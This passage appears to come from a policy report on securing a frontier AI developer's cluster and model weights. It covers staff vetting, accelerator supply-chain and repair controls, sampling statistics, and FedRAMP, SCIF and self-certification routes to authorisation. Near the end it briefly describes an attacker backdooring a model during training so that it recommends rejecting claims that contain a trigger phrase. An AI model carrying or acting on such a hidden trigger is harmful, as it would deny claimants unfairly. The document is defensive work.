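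Just Security proposes judging people by their contacts and conduct, with deeper checks for more sensitive roles. The approach comes from export rules for defence goods, under which some companies screen employees for regular travel to certain countries, business ties there or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. This is fairer than a ban, but it can still count against people who have done nothing wrong. A researcher with parents in Shanghai, for example, will have more such contacts than one whose parents live in Ohio. The developer should ask everyone at a given level the same questions, write down its criteria, and let people appeal to someone outside the security team.

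Under California law, if an employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate's character, the candidate can request a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this deters companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to show a suspected agent what they found. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive material and give the developer only a recommendation. That would protect intelligence sources, but an innocent candidate could lose a job without learning why. Any such scheme should include an independent reviewer who can see the whole file.

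Vetting also doesn't replace export licensing. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A developer that already knows which foreign employees need which systems could respond to such an order without stopping everyone's work.

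### An accelerator from design to disposal

Hardware needs similar vetting, starting years before delivery. SP 800-161 divides the work among three levels: the whole organisation, each line of business and each system. At an AI developer, senior managers might decide which suppliers to exclude, while the cluster team inspects what arrives. The table shows how the main controls apply to one accelerator.

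| Stage | Controls | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | SA-4 | Put security requirements and acceptance criteria in the contract | Require the chip to reject unsigned firmware |
| Choosing a supplier | SR-3, SR-5, SR-6 | Look for weaknesses in the supply chain, buy in ways that reduce risk, and review suppliers | Ask who owns the firm that assembles the boards |
| Manufacture | SR-9, SR-9(1) | Run a programme of tamper protection | Require the chipmaker to control who can alter the design files |
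| Delivery | SR-10, SR-11 | Inspect for tampering and keep out counterfeits | Compare serial numbers with a list sent separately |
| Repair | MA-3, MA-5 | Control tools and supervise technicians | Lend the technician a laptop that stays on site |
| Disposal | MP-6 | Remove information before a part leaves | Shred failed drives |

SR-5 leaves the choice of buying methods to the developer. One option is a blind purchase, in which the seller doesn't know who the end user is. The developer can't hide its identity when ordering 100,000 accelerators, but it could buy some spare parts through a distributor and choose at random which ones to install.

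SR-10 lets the operator inspect at random, at set intervals or when something looks suspicious, such as a change in packaging or factory. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical tests on critical hardware. They also ask the buyer to test a sample of accelerators before acceptance, to confirm that the security features work. The chance that a sample contains at least one bad unit is

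chance of finding a bad unit = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

where *f* is the fraction of bad units and *n* is the number tested. If 1 per cent of the accelerators are bad, testing 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of including one. If an attacker has altered only ten of the 100,000, the chance falls to 3 per cent. Sampling therefore suits faults that affect a whole batch. To look for a few altered units, the developer should verify the identity and firmware of every accelerator by attestation, accepting that a change to the circuits themselves might still go unnoticed.

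### Why buyers have to ask early

Few companies design leading AI accelerators, and they depend on a small group of manufacturers. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips for several of them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. A buyer that dislikes one chipmaker's security terms may find that a competing chipmaker uses the same factory, and switching would also mean rewriting software. The chipmaker usually has other customers waiting, which further weakens the buyer's bargaining position.

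The draft calls for a diverse supply base where feasible and for other protections where the market doesn't offer one. It also calls for the main supplier to pass security terms on to its own suppliers (SR-3(3)). A chipmaker might agree to this for its board assembler but refuse for the factory that makes its chips, because it has little leverage there.

Timing is the other constraint. After tapeout, when engineers send the finished chip design to the factory, the chipmaker can change the firmware but can't add a circuit without revising the chip. The SL5 draft's requirements include memory that the accelerator itself controls and keys that the host can't read, both of which need support in the silicon. If a chip takes three years to go from early design to large deliveries, a developer that wants such hardware in 2029 has to state its requirements in 2026.

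A single developer's request may not sway a leading chipmaker, because the example site's $2 billion order, though large for the developer, is modest for the chipmaker. After checking with competition lawyers, several developers could submit the same written requirements, with tests that show whether a chip meets them. A very large developer could design its own accelerator, though it would still depend on the same factories. The Trusted Foundry programme, under which the Defense Department approves chip manufacturers, is open to private companies only when they are working for the government.

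### Repairs at the example site

A large cluster never stops needing repairs, and each one brings in a part that nobody at the site has used and sends out one that may hold data. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported on 54 days of training with 16,384 accelerators. It attributed 148 unexpected interruptions to faulty accelerators and another 72 to their memory, 220 in all. Applying that rate to the example site gives

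220 ÷ (16,384 × 54/7 weeks) × 100,000 = about 174 faults a week

A cautious planning figure is 174 replacements a week, or roughly one an hour, because Meta counted interruptions and a restart may clear some faults without a new part. The developer should replace this figure with one from its own records once it has them. Failed drives add another 19 parts a week, or about three a day. The times below are invented.

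| Task | Number a week | Time for each | Staff hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and test arriving parts | 193 | 30 minutes | 97 |
| Escort the manufacturer's technicians | 174 | 1 hour | 174 |
| Sanitise or destroy departing parts | 193 | 15 minutes | 48 |

The total is 319 hours, or the work of about eight full-time employees. At $150,000 each, they would cost $1.2 million a year, the same as six hours of computing on the cluster.

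Arriving parts should go first to a test room with no connection to the cluster. Staff check each accelerator's seal and serial number, install it in a spare server, verify its firmware by attestation and run it under load. They also need to know whether it is new, because manufacturers sometimes send refurbished units as warranty replacements, and these may have spent a year in someone else's data centre. The purchase contract can require new parts, or at least a record of each part's history.

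Escorting takes the most time. The repairs would take more than the 168 hours in a week, so they would keep more than one escort busy day and night. Under the SL5 draft, the escort must hold SenL-5, the same level as a custodian of the weights. In the High baseline, MA-5(1) also requires staff to clear the server's memory and remove or disconnect its drives before a technician without access rights starts work. With eight drives in each server, repairing 174 accelerators a week would mean handling nearly 1,400 drives, and any drive removed from its slot could be lost.

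The developer would do better to train its own screened staff to replace accelerators and call the manufacturer only for unusual faults. If one repair in ten needed an outside technician, escorting would fall to about 17 hours a week. The developer could also order compute servers without local drives, if its software can run without them.

MA-3 also requires the developer to approve and monitor the technician's tools. Its enhancements in the Moderate and High baselines cover inspecting tools on arrival and stopping equipment from leaving with the organisation's information on it. Manufacturers often ask for a diagnostic file to investigate a fault. If that file includes a copy of the accelerator's memory, it may contain part of the model. An engineer should review the file before sending anything, and send only the error codes where possible.

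MP-6 requires the developer to sanitise storage media before they leave the data centre, using a method suited to the sensitivity of the information. RAND's guide is stricter about decommissioned hardware and calls for locked storage, a record of everyone who handles it, and destruction. Destroying accelerators would cost far more than destroying drives. Destroying 19 drives a week at $500 each would cost under $10,000. Destroying 174 accelerators at $20,000 each would cost $3.5 million a week, or $181 million a year, if the manufacturer required the failed part back before honouring the warranty.

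The developer should therefore shred drives, even encrypted ones. Snapping one in half isn't enough, because a 2-terabyte drive with eight memory chips holds 250 gigabytes on each chip. Accelerators can usually go back to the manufacturer. Their main memory loses its contents without power, but the board may also have small chips that keep firmware and settings. Before signing the purchase contract, the developer should ask for a written list of these chips and instructions for clearing each one. If the manufacturer won't say what a board retains, the developer can negotiate a price for keeping the boards that have held its most valuable weights, and destroy them instead of returning them.

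Before an accelerator leaves, staff should also remove its identity from the key server's list of accepted devices. Otherwise, someone who extracted the chip's secret key at a repair depot could impersonate a trusted accelerator and request the key to the weights. Staff should keep failed parts in a locked cage, with an inventory, until they are collected. SR-11(2), which is in all three baselines, requires the operator to keep control of components awaiting repair and repaired components awaiting return to service.

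## Assessing the controls and authorising the facility

Before the benefits agency can use the developer's service, an assessor has to check whether the installed controls work, and a senior official has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A private developer without federal customers can follow the same procedure, but it must choose its own assessor and decide who in the company can accept the risk.

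### From the security plan to the decision

| Step | What happens | At the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan (PL-2) | The developer describes the boundary and how it meets each control | 370 entries for the High baseline, including those it has tailored out |
| Assessment plan (CA-2) | The assessor lists what to check, how, and how many of each item; the official approves the list | Which doors to try, which servers to inspect, when to test |
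| Assessment (CA-2) | The assessor gathers evidence | Visits, interviews, log reviews and attempted break-ins |
| Report (CA-2) | The assessor records each finding | The developer fixes simple faults, and the assessor checks them again |
| Plan of action and milestones (CA-5) | The developer lists the remaining weaknesses, with deadlines | See the examples below |
| Decision (CA-6) | The official accepts the risk, sets conditions or refuses | The agency's official decides for the agency's service |
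| Continuous monitoring (CA-7) | The developer keeps checking and reports changes | Daily firmware checks, monthly reviews of access lists |

The assessor must be independent if the system is Moderate or High (CA-2(1)). An engineer who configured the BMC network shouldn't assess it, because she would probably repeat any mistake she made the first time.

The plan of action and milestones, usually shortened to POA&M, shows the official what is still wrong. These entries are invented:

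| Weakness | Protection in the meantime | Deadline | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loading dock logs entries but not exits | A guard writes down each exit | 60 days | Landlord |
| 310 BMCs run firmware with a known flaw | Switches block all traffic except from the management servers | 7 days | Cluster operator |
| A test file left through the backup network | Staff have disconnected that network | Before authorization | Developer |
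| No alternate site is ready for the agency's service | The agency can process claims by hand | 9 months | Developer |

The official could reasonably authorise the service with the first, second and fourth weaknesses still open, but not the third, because someone could use it to steal the weights before it was fixed. The official can also attach conditions, such as an expiry date or a limit on the kinds of records that staff may paste into prompts. A POA&M can easily become a list of faults that nobody fixes, so the official should ask every month how many deadlines have passed.

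According to Mondaq's *Time For A Change*, FedRAMP's 2026 rules retire both the security plan and the POA&M for cloud providers, which must adopt new rules on detecting and reporting vulnerabilities by 7 December 2026. Schellman, an assessment firm, lists a Certification Package Overview and a Security Decision Record as replacements for the security plan. SP 800-53 still requires a POA&M, so a developer that also runs a system on an agency's behalf outside FedRAMP would have to maintain both kinds of paperwork.

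### How assessors gather evidence

SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), the companion to the control catalogue, contains a procedure for assessing each control. NIST published the current edition, Revision 5, in January 2022 and updated it in August 2025 to match the latest release of the catalogue. Assessors can examine documents, equipment and activities; interview people; or test a mechanism by operating it and comparing the result with what should happen.

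For each method, the assessor chooses a depth (how thoroughly to look) and a coverage (how many things to look at), each of which can be basic, focused or comprehensive. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* explains the differences. At basic depth, an assessor checks a document for required content and obvious errors. At focused depth she studies it more closely, and at comprehensive depth she analyses whether it is correct, complete and consistent. Basic coverage means a representative sample. Focused coverage adds particular items that matter to the result, and comprehensive coverage adds still more items.

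NIST doesn't expect an assessor to use every method on every control. The organisation chooses how much work is enough to support its decision at a reasonable cost. Two assessors can therefore follow SP 800-53A correctly and do very different amounts of work, so anyone relying on a report should check the assessment's depth and coverage before reading the findings.

NIST also used to provide assessment cases, which are worked examples with specific steps for the assessor. They correspond to an old edition of the catalogue, and NIST has said it won't write new ones, though assessors may use them as models. The cases include useful advice on the order in which to assess controls. For example, an assessor of PE-3 should probably check the list of authorised people (PE-2) first, because if the list is outdated, a door that works correctly may still admit people who should no longer have access.

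### PE-3 at the example site

The procedure for PE-3 contains 12 statements that the assessor must confirm or reject, as shown in *PE*, an unofficial web copy of NIST's text. One is that "visitors are escorted". Others cover the logs, the inventory of badges and keys, and changing locks after someone leaves. The suggested methods are examining logs, inventories and doors, interviewing the people responsible for access, and testing the devices and processes that control entry.

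The table shows how the work might grow with depth and coverage. Each column includes the work in the columns before it.

| Method | Basic | Focused | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Read the access procedure and a day of door logs | Compare a month of entries with the list of authorised people | Trace every exception in a quarter to an approval, and compare the logs with camera footage |
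| Interview | Ask the guard supervisor how visitors sign in | Question night guards and loading dock staff | Question guards from every shift separately, and resolve any differences in their answers |
| Test | Try an expired badge at the front door | Try it at the loading dock, and try to follow an employee inside | Repeat the attempts without warning at different hours, including during deliveries and a power test |

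Suppose the front door rejects the expired badge, but a guard at the loading dock waves the assessor through at 5 a.m. because she is carrying a box. The written procedure is correct and the supervisor described it accurately, so only the test would have revealed the fault. The assessor would record the statement about verifying each person's authorisation as "other than satisfied", SP 800-53A's term for a failure, even though the other 11 statements passed.

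AT&T's *Apx M12 Physical and Environmental Protection High Impact* (2018), an older worksheet for High systems, tells assessors to get approval before testing physical access points. At the example site, both the developer and the landlord have to approve the tests, because the landlord's guards might otherwise call the police. The guards on duty shouldn't know the date, so the lease needs to allow unannounced tests and give the assessor access to the landlord's logs.

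The assessor also has to check the parameters the developer chose. FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)*, part of its 2026 reference, lists no FedRAMP-assigned values for PE-2 or PE-3. A newly certified service may no longer follow the 90-day review in the older FedRAMP High baseline, so a customer should ask to see the interval the provider has set.

### What a sample can show

An assessor can't inspect all 12,500 servers by hand, so she tests a sample, using the same formula as for newly delivered accelerators. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the servers are faulty, she has to test *n* of them and find no fault, where

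0.99^*n* < 0.05, which gives *n* = 299

A clean sample of 299 is good evidence that the developer's configuration tools work, because a mistake in those tools would usually affect hundreds or thousands of servers. But more than 100 of the 12,500 servers could still be faulty. If an attacker has altered only one server, the chance of catching it is 299 ÷ 12,500, or about 2.4 per cent.

| Altered servers among 12,500 | Chance that a sample of 299 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
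|---|---|---|
| 125 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 22% | About 3,200 |
| 1 | 2.4% | 11,875 |

Even if the assessor drew a fresh sample of 299 servers every month, she would have only a 25 per cent chance of finding the altered server within a year. These figures assume that she recognises an altered server whenever she inspects one, which is optimistic if the attacker has hidden code in firmware.

The sample must also be random. If the developer picks the 299 servers, or the assessor picks the ones nearest the door, the calculation no longer applies. A server missing from the inventory can't be selected, so the assessor should check the inventory against purchase records and the number of active network ports before drawing the sample. She might also add servers that technicians repaired last week or that have an unusual firmware version. These are more likely to reveal a problem, but a clean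 result from them doesn't strengthen the 95 per cent claim.

### When to check every machine

The developer should check every machine when compromising one is enough to cause a serious loss and an attacker can choose which one. Both conditions apply to the servers that hold weights and to the management servers and BMCs that control them.

Attestation, in which a chip gives a signed report of the firmware it started with, makes it practical to check every server. If each check takes 30 seconds and the verifier can handle 100 servers at a time, the whole site takes about an hour. The developer should use the results for access control as well as reporting. A server that fails the check or doesn't respond should not receive the key to the weights or join a training job. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further, calling for continuous verification of attestation, with logs that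 reveal tampering.

The assessor then tests whether the check can be fooled, instead of opening 299 servers. She could install unapproved firmware on 20 spare servers and confirm that the key server withholds keys from all 20. She could also replay yesterday's report from a healthy server, or disconnect the verifier to see whether the key server starts releasing keys without it. She should also count the active ports on the cluster's switches and account for any that don't belong to a server that passed.

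Attestation covers only the components it measures. A clean report from an accelerator doesn't establish that the BMC beside it is clean, and attestation won't detect a small recording device attached to a cable. The developer still needs to physically inspect a sample of servers, and 299 is a reasonable number if the concern is careless installation. Controls on who can enter the hall probably protect against a planted device better than sampling does.

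The agency's service runs on only 200 servers, so it can be assessed more strictly. The assessor would need to test 190 of them to find a single altered server with 95 per cent confidence, and might as well test all 200.

### Assessing a cluster that changes every week

An assessment describes the site as it was when the assessor visited. At the example site, technicians replace up to 174 accelerators a week, or about 9,000 a year. If faults occur at random, about half of the 12,500 servers will contain at least one replacement accelerator by the next annual assessment. The developer also rebuilds its compute servers from a master image every week, so the software the assessor examined may have been replaced before she finishes her report.

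The assessor should concentrate on the processes that produce each change. If she has tested how staff approve the master image, how servers check it and how the cluster rejects a server that doesn't match, next week's rebuild doesn't need a new assessment. Untested exceptions could undermine that conclusion, so she should look closely at emergency changes and ask how many bypassed the normal process.

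The developer and the official should agree in advance how much review each kind of change needs. Replacing a failed accelerator with the same model is routine and needs only an automatic record. A new firmware version or an additional hall of the same design might need a short check before it goes live. A new generation of accelerators, a second building or a new outside connection changes the basis of the original decision, so the official should see a fresh assessment first.

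FedRAMP's new rules similarly require a provider applying for certification to supply a package showing the service's status, which the provider must have verified within the previous seven days (FedRAMP, 2026). After certification, the provider must keep the package current "using automation as changes occur" (rules quoted in FedScoop). FedRAMP also says assessors will do more to verify processes and outcomes, rather than only reviewing static documents.

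The evidence has to be machine-readable for this to work. NIST publishes its catalogue in OSCAL, a format that lets software read controls, plans and assessment results. FedRAMP's rules come with their own data formats. A useful record would be digitally signed and would list the control, the server, the time, the result and the tool that produced it. An agency with 30 suppliers could then search for every server that has missed a firmware update instead of reading 30 reports.

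FedTech reports that about ten providers in the first 20x pilot showed they could replace a yearly snapshot of their security with online "trust centers" that report it in near real time. But as of May 2026 most agencies hadn't yet reviewed a 20x package, and more data won't improve an agency's decisions unless it has someone to interpret the data.

Automated evidence has two other weaknesses. Much of it comes from the management plane, so an intruder who controls that plane might make all 12,500 servers appear healthy. The developer should send signed attestation reports straight from the hardware to a separate log store, and give the assessor access to that store rather than just a dashboard. Automated checks also tend to cover controls that are easy to measure. A door controller can record a valid badge at 5:02 a.m., but not that the guard held the door for the person behind.

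### Who assesses and who accepts the risk

The same building can need several approvals, each from a different authority.

| Route | Who assesses | Who decides | What the decision covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency authorization | The agency's own team or a contractor | A senior agency official | One system |
| FedRAMP | An independent assessor that the provider hires | FedRAMP certifies the service; each agency's official accepts the risk of using it | A cloud service |
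| Defense Department cloud | An independent assessor, whose work the Defense Information Systems Agency reviews | The agency gives provisional authorization; the military user's official accepts the risk | A cloud service at one IL |
| SCIF accreditation | Government reviewers, including a TEMPEST specialist if needed | A government accrediting official | A room or building; networks need separate approval |
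| SL5 draft | The company | The company's chief security officer or site security manager | The company's own secure areas |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that FedRAMP now issues a "certification" so that nobody confuses it with an agency's authorization to operate. The benefits agency's official must still decide whether a certified service suits claimants' records. A listing on FedRAMP's marketplace means even less, because since July FedRAMP has let providers appear there while still preparing (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026).

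FedRAMP providers choose and pay their own assessors, which gives an assessor some reason to avoid upsetting a client. Programme rules and FedRAMP's review limit this problem. An agency that hired its own assessor would face a different pressure, since its managers may be impatient to start using the service. Customers can at least find out who the assessor is, because FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) directs providers to share, generally in public, the name of their current assessment service and the date of their next monitoring report.

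In September 2025 the Department of Defense announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its version of the Risk Management Framework, with more automation and continuous monitoring. The announcement did not cancel existing authorisations, so different offices may use different procedures for some time. Before hiring an assessor, a developer should ask the official who will decide on the authorisation which procedure applies.

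SCIF accreditation starts much earlier than the others. In a presentation, the Society of American Military Engineers says the accrediting official approves the design and oversees construction. The site security manager submits checklists and floor plans, which a government TEMPEST specialist often reviews. Once the official grants interim or final accreditation, staff can move in classified equipment and set up the networks, which then need their own accreditation, possibly from someone else.

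That sequence could be expensive for an AI cluster. A hall with 10,000 accelerators left ready but unused for 30 days would waste $14.4 million of computing at $2 per accelerator-hour. The developer should bring the network's accrediting official into the design at the same time as the building's, and ask early whether interim accreditation would let it install the racks.

### Certifying one's own site

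The SL5 draft lets a company accredit its own site, which has practical advantages. No government office accredits rooms for private model weights. A company official can also approve a change the same day, and knows the site better than a visiting assessor.

But she works for the company that wants to start training. If refusing to certify a hall would leave it idle at $480,000 a day, her chief executive will want a very good reason for the refusal. A government accrediting official doesn't depend on the developer for her salary, and can compare the site with others she has seen. Thiergart and colleagues list as unresolved whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, and what the answer implies for a site's actual security.

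Self-certification is a reasonable way to manage a project but weak evidence for anyone outside the company. A developer that wants customers or insurers to believe its SL5 claim could have its board hire an outside assessor, who would report to the board rather than to the security officer. The board, which is in a position to delay a training run, would then accept the remaining risk. The developer should also show customers the assessment's scope, depth and coverage, and the number of serious weaknesses still open, since they would learn very little from "SL5 certified" alone.

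### AI services and facilities already authorised

Most public information is about services. Will reported that Perplexity has a Class C certificate, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini also hold FedRAMP certifications. None of these services could yet have a full 20x certificate at Class D, the class closest to High.

The classified examples are more isolated. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had deployed OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection. The work took 18 months and included overhauling an existing supercomputer in Iowa. The service still had to be tested and accredited after it was running, so the 18 months shouldn't be read as the time needed for authorisation.

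In November 2025 Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity for government customers. The project would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, almost nine times the power of the example site, with construction to begin in 2026. The $50 billion covers buildings and equipment, so it isn't a guide to the cost of security or authorization. The announcement suggests that a provider can plan to meet government security requirements at the scale of a frontier cluster, but it isn't evidence that the finished sites will pass assessment.

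The clearest public case of a private company's model weights moving into a government facility is at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would deploy one of its reasoning models for researchers at three national laboratories. The model would run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos with 2,560 of NVIDIA's combined CPU and GPU chips. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network that year. The announcements described the purpose and the hardware, but not an authorization boundary or what the approval cost.

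Better cost figures are available for ordinary cloud services. The Government Accountability Office reported in January 2024 that estimates of the cost of a FedRAMP authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Even several million dollars would be small for the example site, where a day of computing costs $4.8 million. Engineers' time on the assessment and any delay in opening the service are likely to matter more.

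### The service and the site where its model was trained

An authorization covers only what is inside its boundary, and the cluster where a model was trained is usually outside. Perplexity, for instance, offers models from other developers as well as its own. A certificate for its service is evidence about how Perplexity handles an agency's questions, but not about the data centres where those developers trained their models. Similarly, security controls at Los Alamos protect only the laboratory's copy of the weights, and OpenAI has to protect the others.

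The security of the training site matters in different ways to the agency and the developer. If someone steals the weights from the site, the agency's records may be unaffected. But if someone tampers with the model during training, the agency receives the damaged model even if the service that provides it is well run. For example, an attacker might train the model to recommend rejecting claims that contain a certain phrase, and no check of doors or firmware at the service's own site would find this.

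The agency can ask the provider for a signed fingerprint of the model and a record of everywhere the model has been stored. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody changed the file after the developer signed it, but not that the file was sound when it was signed. The agency therefore needs evidence about the training site too, such as a separate assessment of its access controls, checkpoint signatures and handling of training data. It could ask for this evidence under the controls on outside services (SA-9) and suppliers (SR-6).

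A provider that buys access to someone else's model may be unable to supply any of this evidence. The agency's official could still accept the risk if staff check every answer and a mistake would do little harm. If the service decides claims automatically, the official should want the evidence before authorising it.

At the example site, the developer serves the agency from the same site where it trains its models. If the authorised system is the 200 servers that answer the agency's prompts, the authorisation is no evidence about the security of the other 12,300. A developer in this position may be tempted to advertise the authorisation as if it covered the whole site.

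### How authorised systems have fared against capable attackers

There appears to be no public comparison of break-in rates between similar systems with and without an authorisation, or between Moderate and High systems. The available evidence comes mostly from reviews of serious breaches, which are a biased sample because attacks that a control stopped are not publicly reported.

The most relevant review is the Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report on Microsoft, whose cloud services held FedRAMP authorizations. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen signing key to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years earlier. The board, a government panel that included outside experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security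 culture was inadequate.

The Low, Moderate and High baselines already required better key management, since all three include SC-12, which covers cryptographic keys. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw let the hackers use it to enter government ones. An assessor who examined only the system that served the government could have missed the key. At the example site, the equivalent would be a signing key on a researcher's test system that the production key server also happened to trust.

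The case also provides some evidence for the controls. The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed, because it collected detailed mail logs and had written its own alert for unusual access. The board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine older authorisations and that the government hold special reviews of authorised services after serious incidents.

An authorisation can also depend on a description that leaves out something important. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, with US "digital escorts" entering the commands. Some escorts lacked the skill to judge what they were typing. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had given the department mentioned the escorts but didn't say that the engineers were abroad. The department ended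 the practice. ProPublica didn't establish that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data, but the case shows why an assessor should watch a repair rather than rely on the plan's description of it.

Official testing is also discouraging, because it shows that an agency subject to FISMA can miss a patient attacker. In 2023 a team from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, imitating a hostile state, broke into a civilian agency's network and went undetected for about five months. The published account doesn't name the agency or give its systems' impact levels, so it's unclear whether the High baseline would have done better.

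Skipping the procedure is no better. In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were operating without a valid one. The following year the office disclosed the theft of millions of background investigation records. An organisation that hasn't examined half of the systems due for authorisation on time probably has other problems, although missing paperwork doesn't itself let a hacker in.

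An assessment also involves far less effort than the attacks that frontier developers fear. Penetration tests are limited in time, resources and skills, according to NIST's text on them, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8 Mappings*. Four testers working at the example site for three weeks would spend 12 person-weeks. The attacker in the SL5 draft has the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, which over two years would be nearly 9,000 times as much effort.

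The developer can't close a gap of that size by adding testers, but it can make better use of the ones it has. It could give them an ordinary administrator's account on the first day, so they don't spend two of their three weeks getting in. They would then try to reach the weights and move a dummy copy out, while the developer measured how far they got and how long its staff took to notice. The official deciding whether to trust the site with a valuable model would learn more from those two results than from the number of controls that passed.
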